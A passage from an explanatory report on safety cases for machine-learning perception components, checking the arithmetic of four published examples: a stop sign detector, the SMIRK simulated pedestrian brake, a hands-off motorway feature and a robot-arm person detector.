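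Salay and colleagues designed their linking argument to limit the work needed after a model update. The list of hazards, the formulas and the test sets can usually stay the same. Developers measure the new model's miss rates and recalculate the crash risk. They still have to check the old assumptions, because the new model may fail on different objects or more times in a row.

The world can also change while the model stays the same, as it did when electric scooters appeared. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online monitoring, which checks the component while it operates, and offline monitoring, in which people review whether the requirements themselves are still suitable. In a trial of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, such a review revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue,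 an error that a monitor checking only the diagnosis would have missed.

Gohar and colleagues want the record of an unresolved defeater to include the events that should trigger a new review. For a pedestrian detector, these might be a new camera, an expansion to another city or repeated misses in one kind of weather. Burton and Herd say that if new evidence contradicts the argument, the operator may have to withdraw the system or restrict its operating conditions until there is a new argument. Waymo imposed such a restriction when it stopped freeway driving after its cars kept entering closed lanes.

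### Whether safety cases find defects

According to Habli and colleagues, critics object that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. They add that, in practice, organisations adopt safety cases because the approach seems reasonable, without conclusive evidence that it is useful. They also point to the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, after which a review highlighted the risk that a safety case becomes a paperwork exercise that does little for safety.

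Recent work has made flaws in safety cases easier to describe, but this does not show that safety cases make products safer. The taxonomy and the defeater cards both come from studies of documents. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and left user studies to later work. Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS in further case studies, which they expect to provide qualitative insights into whether the method is feasible and produces clear safety cases.

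Reviewers are also in short supply. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes manual review of safety cases as slow, laborious and requiring considerable expertise, and calls for partial automation. An automated reviewer might detect that a claim has no evidence attached, but to determine that evidence from German roads may not apply, it would need information about where the car will drive.

Researchers could test directly whether a safety argument adds anything to ordinary testing. They could give several teams the same detector with known weaknesses, such as a high miss rate for wheelchair users or labels that cut off people's arms. Half the teams would build a safety case, and the others would spend the same time on ordinary testing. The researchers would then compare how many weaknesses each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

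## Safety cases worked through for particular detectors

Four published examples each develop a safety argument with specific numbers for one perception task. They cover a stop sign detector, a pedestrian emergency brake, a hands-off driving feature and a person detector beside a robot arm. All four are illustrations or research systems, not safety cases for products on sale. They are useful because anyone can check the arithmetic, and in several places the numbers do not support the stated requirement.

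### From missed signs per 1,000 miles to a score of 0.90

The stop sign detector with which Paterson and colleagues explain AMLAS also appears in a report for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes it through the development steps of that specification:

1. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
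2. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign.
3. The camera records each sign many times during the approach. The designers decide in how many frames the detector has to find it, and at what distance, so that the car can stop comfortably.
4. This leads to the requirements that Paterson and colleagues also use: detection in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, false signs in fewer than 1 per cent, and a position error of at most 1.2 metres. The developers then replace them with a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

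Hawkins gives no figures for the first three steps, so readers cannot check whether the 95 per cent follows from them. The limit on false signs is lenient on its own, because at 30 images a second a detector just within it could report a false stop sign about every three seconds. The software that processes the detector's output therefore has to wait until the detector has reported a sign in several images, which makes the car more likely to miss a real one.

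The score of 0.90 has to hold in a range of conditions: four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. Together they make 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind. Even spread evenly, that is less than one image per combination for each kind of sign, though many combinations may not be viable. The developers added synthetic images to fill gaps, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

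The evidence that the data meet the other requirements is mainly procedural. Every labelled box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part, so the developers train the annotators and check a random sample of boxes. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera. They come from a different camera, but Hawkins accepts this because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution.

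The developers also remove German signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, but British traffic keeps to the left, so the sign usually appears on the other side of the image. Hawkins reports no test on British roads that would show whether this matters.

### A haze level of 0.5

The developers train many candidate models, discard those that fail on internal test data, and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. People not involved in development then create the final test images. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

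Hawkins does not relate that level to visibility, and the requirement describes fog only as none, low, medium or high. If a level of 0.5 means that haze supplies half of each pixel's brightness, a sign 80 metres away reaches it when visibility is about 350 metres, by the fog formula that Mohamed and Huang used. At a visibility of 150 metres, haze would supply 80 per cent of the brightness. On this reading, the model could pass the test up to 0.5 and still fail in fairly ordinary fog.

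The test was also supposed to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no human results for comparison. He mentions renegotiating the requirement as one remedy, so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then have to recognise when fog exceeds that level, but Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from a camera image.

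### Good placement can hide missed signs

Under a composite score such as mean average precision, accurate boxes can compensate for missed signs. A common version averages the score over ten overlap thresholds, from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.95. For example, one detector might find 92 per cent of the signs, with no false alarms and almost perfect boxes, and score 0.92. Another might find 99 per cent, also with no false alarms, but score only 0.79 because its boxes have an IoU of about 0.87 and so count as correct at only eight of the ten thresholds.

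With a limit of 0.90, the first detector passes and the second fails, even though the first misses eight times as many signs and only the second meets the 95 per cent requirement.

The score is also a poor substitute for the limit of 1.2 metres. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from its apparent size. With a typical camera, a sign 75 centimetres wide might cover 9.4 pixels at a distance of 80 metres. If the predicted box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still 0.82, but the estimated distance falls to 72 metres, an error more than six times the limit. Hawkins does not include the required justification that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

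### Missed frames and missed signs

Another weakness of the requirement to find a sign in 95 per cent of frames is that it doesn't specify how the missed frames are distributed. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres to a stop sign in almost six seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 a second. If the detector misses 5 per cent of them at random, it misses about nine, scattered over the approach. The probability of missing ten particular frames in a row is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

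However, consecutive images show the same sign against much the same background, so whatever hides it in one image usually hides it in the next. Suppose the detector never finds 1 sign in 100, perhaps because ivy covers half of it, and misses the others in 4 per cent of frames. Its overall miss rate is just under 5 per cent, so it meets the requirement. But the chance of ten misses in a row is at least 1 in 100, about 100 billion times higher than if misses were independent. A car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would, on average, fail to detect one of them entirely.

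Developers can avoid this problem by counting signs instead of frames. If the detector finds all 300 of 300 different, randomly chosen signs in time, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated how much the pattern of misses matters. They replaced the perception system of the driving software Apollo with a model that switches each object at random between detected and undetected, so they could vary the share of frames with a detection separately from the average length of the gaps. For example, a vehicle that is detected 90 per cent of the time may be missed for a tenth of a second every second, or for three seconds every half minute.

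In the test, the car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The researchers ran each setting at least 30 times. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions far more than the share of frames with a detection, which stopped mattering above about 75 per cent. That figure is specific to this software and these simple scenarios, but requiring detection in 95 per cent of frames does not limit how long the gaps can be.

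The stopped-car argument by Salay and colleagues sets a limit of 14 missed frames per approach, a measure more directly related to the hazard. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the argument, with the same limit, for a detector that draws two-dimensional boxes. The limit depends on the tracking software, the frame rate and the brakes, so each vehicle needs its own calculation.

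### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its pedestrian detector. They used AMLAS and believe theirs was the first complete application by people other than its inventors. The system works in four steps:

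1. Radar detects an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the system passes the camera image to a YOLOv5 detector trained only on pedestrians.
2. If the detector reports a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
3. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
4. If the report passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

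When the autoencoder rejects a detected pedestrian, the car does not brake, leaving the driver to respond. The check therefore prevents false braking, but it may increase the number of missed pedestrians and cannot reduce it. The developers considered false braking especially hard to control because the driver cannot counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

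SMIRK's operational design domain is very narrow. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. The simulator provided eight human figures, and each followed the same 616 paths. The developers used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, so the detector had not seen any of the figures in the final test. They also included cubes, pyramids and other shapes that should not trigger the brakes.

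Engineers from a company that did not help develop the model ran the verification on 208,884 images. The table shows results within 80 metres, except for misses, which have a limit only within 50 metres.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 metres | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
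| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raises too many false alarms. Adding the autoencoder solves this by cutting them from 330 to 23, but it also raises the number of misses from 210 to 2,972, so the system no longer meets the last requirement. Borg and colleagues still count that requirement as met because they use a limit of 3 per cent of such sequences in their table of results, although the limit in the requirement is 1 per cent. Neither version of the system meets all four limits as originally written.

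### The construction worker

The published results also show whom the autoencoder rejects. These are the misses for the three figures in the verification data, at all distances:

| Figure | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involve the construction worker. The training data included no construction worker, and the autoencoder probably treats his clothes as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues call children the most difficult group, but most misses of the boy occurred when he was more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements.

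All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. The data contain about 29,000 images of the worker at that distance, so the autoencoder makes the system miss him in about 9 per cent of them, which exceeds the limit of 7 per cent. The average over all three figures is within the limit, at 3.2 per cent. Another requirement states that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

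Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. A single rejection before braking begins could therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian. The share of pedestrians missed could be higher or lower than the share of images missed, depending on when the rejections occur.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of figure, speed, distance and angle to 25 scenarios that include every pair of values. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker. It also passed the same 25 scenarios with small random changes, and it never braked for a geometric shape. But even if all 50 runs with pedestrians had been independent random samples, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake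 in fewer than about 6 per cent of cases.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when a woman ran towards it from 20 metres away, and it hit her at 15.99 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have slowed the car to about 6 m/s. Borg and colleagues report that the car braked but barely slowed, and they don't explain why. Correct perception did not prevent this collision, and a test of the detector on stored images would have missed the problem.

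Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulated scenes contain only what the developers put there, so they include very few objects that the detector could mistake for a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. With the autoencoder, the system missed 22 per cent of people who were partly outside the image. The autoencoder was also so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow domain, but warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

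### Hands off on the wrong road

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, describes a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they continue to supervise. The perception task it considers is recognising whether the car is on a permitted road, not detecting an obstacle. If the system mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may offer hands-free driving there, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

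Under ISO 26262, the engineers give this error the lowest classification, which calls for ordinary quality management without special safety measures. Their reason is that the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same error requires a further assessment, because it can cause severe injury and drivers cannot always control it. The paper assumes that this assessment finds the risk too high, and derives requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. They include:

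- **Redundancy:** the system combines satellite positioning, camera and radar to determine whether the car is on a permitted road.
- **Accuracy:** at least 99 per cent of its classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours.
- **Monitoring:** the system calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If the value falls below 0.80, it alerts the driver and starts to slow the car within a tenth of a second.
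- **Calibration:** it checks the camera and the satellite positioning every ten minutes.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the engineers have not tested a system against them. The two accuracy figures, 99 per cent and one error in ten hours, are also inconsistent if both refer to single classifications. At five classifications a second, the system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so an accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 errors. One error in ten hours requires an accuracy of 99.9994 per cent. The figures are compatible only if the hourly one refers to something else, such as errors that remain after the system has combined many classifications.

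Abbaspour and colleagues suggest comparing the measured risk with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would meet the target only if at most 1 in 1,000 of these errors led to an undesired event, and the paper gives no evidence that so few would.

One of the safety reactions could create a new hazard. If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car has to alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. On a motorway, faster traffic could hit it from behind.

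### A person beside a robot arm

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany built a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The arm may keep working when an automated transport vehicle passes, so the system has to distinguish people from vehicles. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues borrow the development process of ISO/PAS 8800 because standards for industrial machines give little guidance on machine learning.

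Three ceiling cameras watch the area from different angles. On a deliberately difficult test set of 2,520 images, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25.2 per cent. The relevant safety level permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To bridge this gap, Kurzidem and colleagues combine successive images and look for the smallest number *n* that satisfies

$$0.2518^{\,n} < 10^{-5}$$

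If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses a person in nine consecutive images is about 4 in a million.

This compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour. The white paper does not state how many images the system processes per second. At ten per second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine. If someone were always in view, the detector would miss them in all nine images of a group about 0.016 times an hour, which is 1,600 times the limit. Under the same assumptions, groups of 15 images would meet the limit. Each group would last 1.5 seconds, during which a worker walking at the researchers' assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second could come 2.4 metres closer.

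Longer groups of images cannot solve the problem of dependent misses. Kurzidem and colleagues state that their calculation is valid only if the images are statistically independent and the detector has no systematic errors, but they found such errors. The detector can miss a person who is tying a shoe, hidden behind a box or wearing a fire protection suit. Tying a shoe can take ten seconds, so if the detector misses a worker doing this in the first image, it may well miss the worker in all of the next 100.

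The researchers therefore add two measures that do not depend on waiting. The three cameras are meant to help detect hidden people, and a conventional motion detection program is meant to help detect people in unusual poses. Motion detection fails in different ways from a neural network, but it may miss a crouching person who hardly moves. It also reacts to the transport vehicles, although the arm is not supposed to stop for them. The white paper does not report how many of the 1,897 misses either measure would catch.

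Kurzidem and colleagues also warn that a detector can have high mean average precision and still make systematic errors, and they recommend counting misses and false alarms directly. Hawkins, however, uses mean average precision as the main requirement for the stop sign detector.

### Gaps in the four arguments

| Example | Main measures | Number in support | What the developers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
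| Stop signs | Balanced and synthetic data, independent testing | Score of 0.90 up to haze level 0.5 | German images and artificial haze resemble British roads and fog |
| SMIRK | Autoencoder, rules, unseen figures in the final test | False positives reduced from 330 to 23 | The simulator represents the operating domain well enough |
| Hands-off driving | Three kinds of sensor, confidence threshold, calibration checks | None measured | The sensors provide independent information |
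| Robot arm | Three cameras, motion detection, groups of nine images | 25.2% of people missed per image | Misses in successive images are independent |

None of the examples includes a measured failure rate per sign, per pedestrian or per hour of operation. The stop sign and robot examples start from a limit on such a rate but then measure something else, and the hands-off example has no measurements. SMIRK comes closest with its requirement for sequences of five images, but these span half a second, which is much shorter than an encounter with a pedestrian.

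The examples also mostly test each measure on its own. Only Borg and colleagues publish results with and without a runtime check, broken down by type of pedestrian. The added detail makes their system, SMIRK, look worse than the others, but it also lets outsiders see that the autoencoder rejects construction workers.

Companies have reasons to publish less. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and removed most traces of who had contributed what. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, published a framework for its safety case in 2021. It is a tree of claims supporting the main claim that the automated driving system is acceptably safe. According to Salay and colleagues, even its most detailed claims are general, for example that the engineering process suits a safety-critical design. The claims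 do not cover individual components, so the framework gives no miss rate for a detector and no way to calculate how a better detector would change the risk of a crash.
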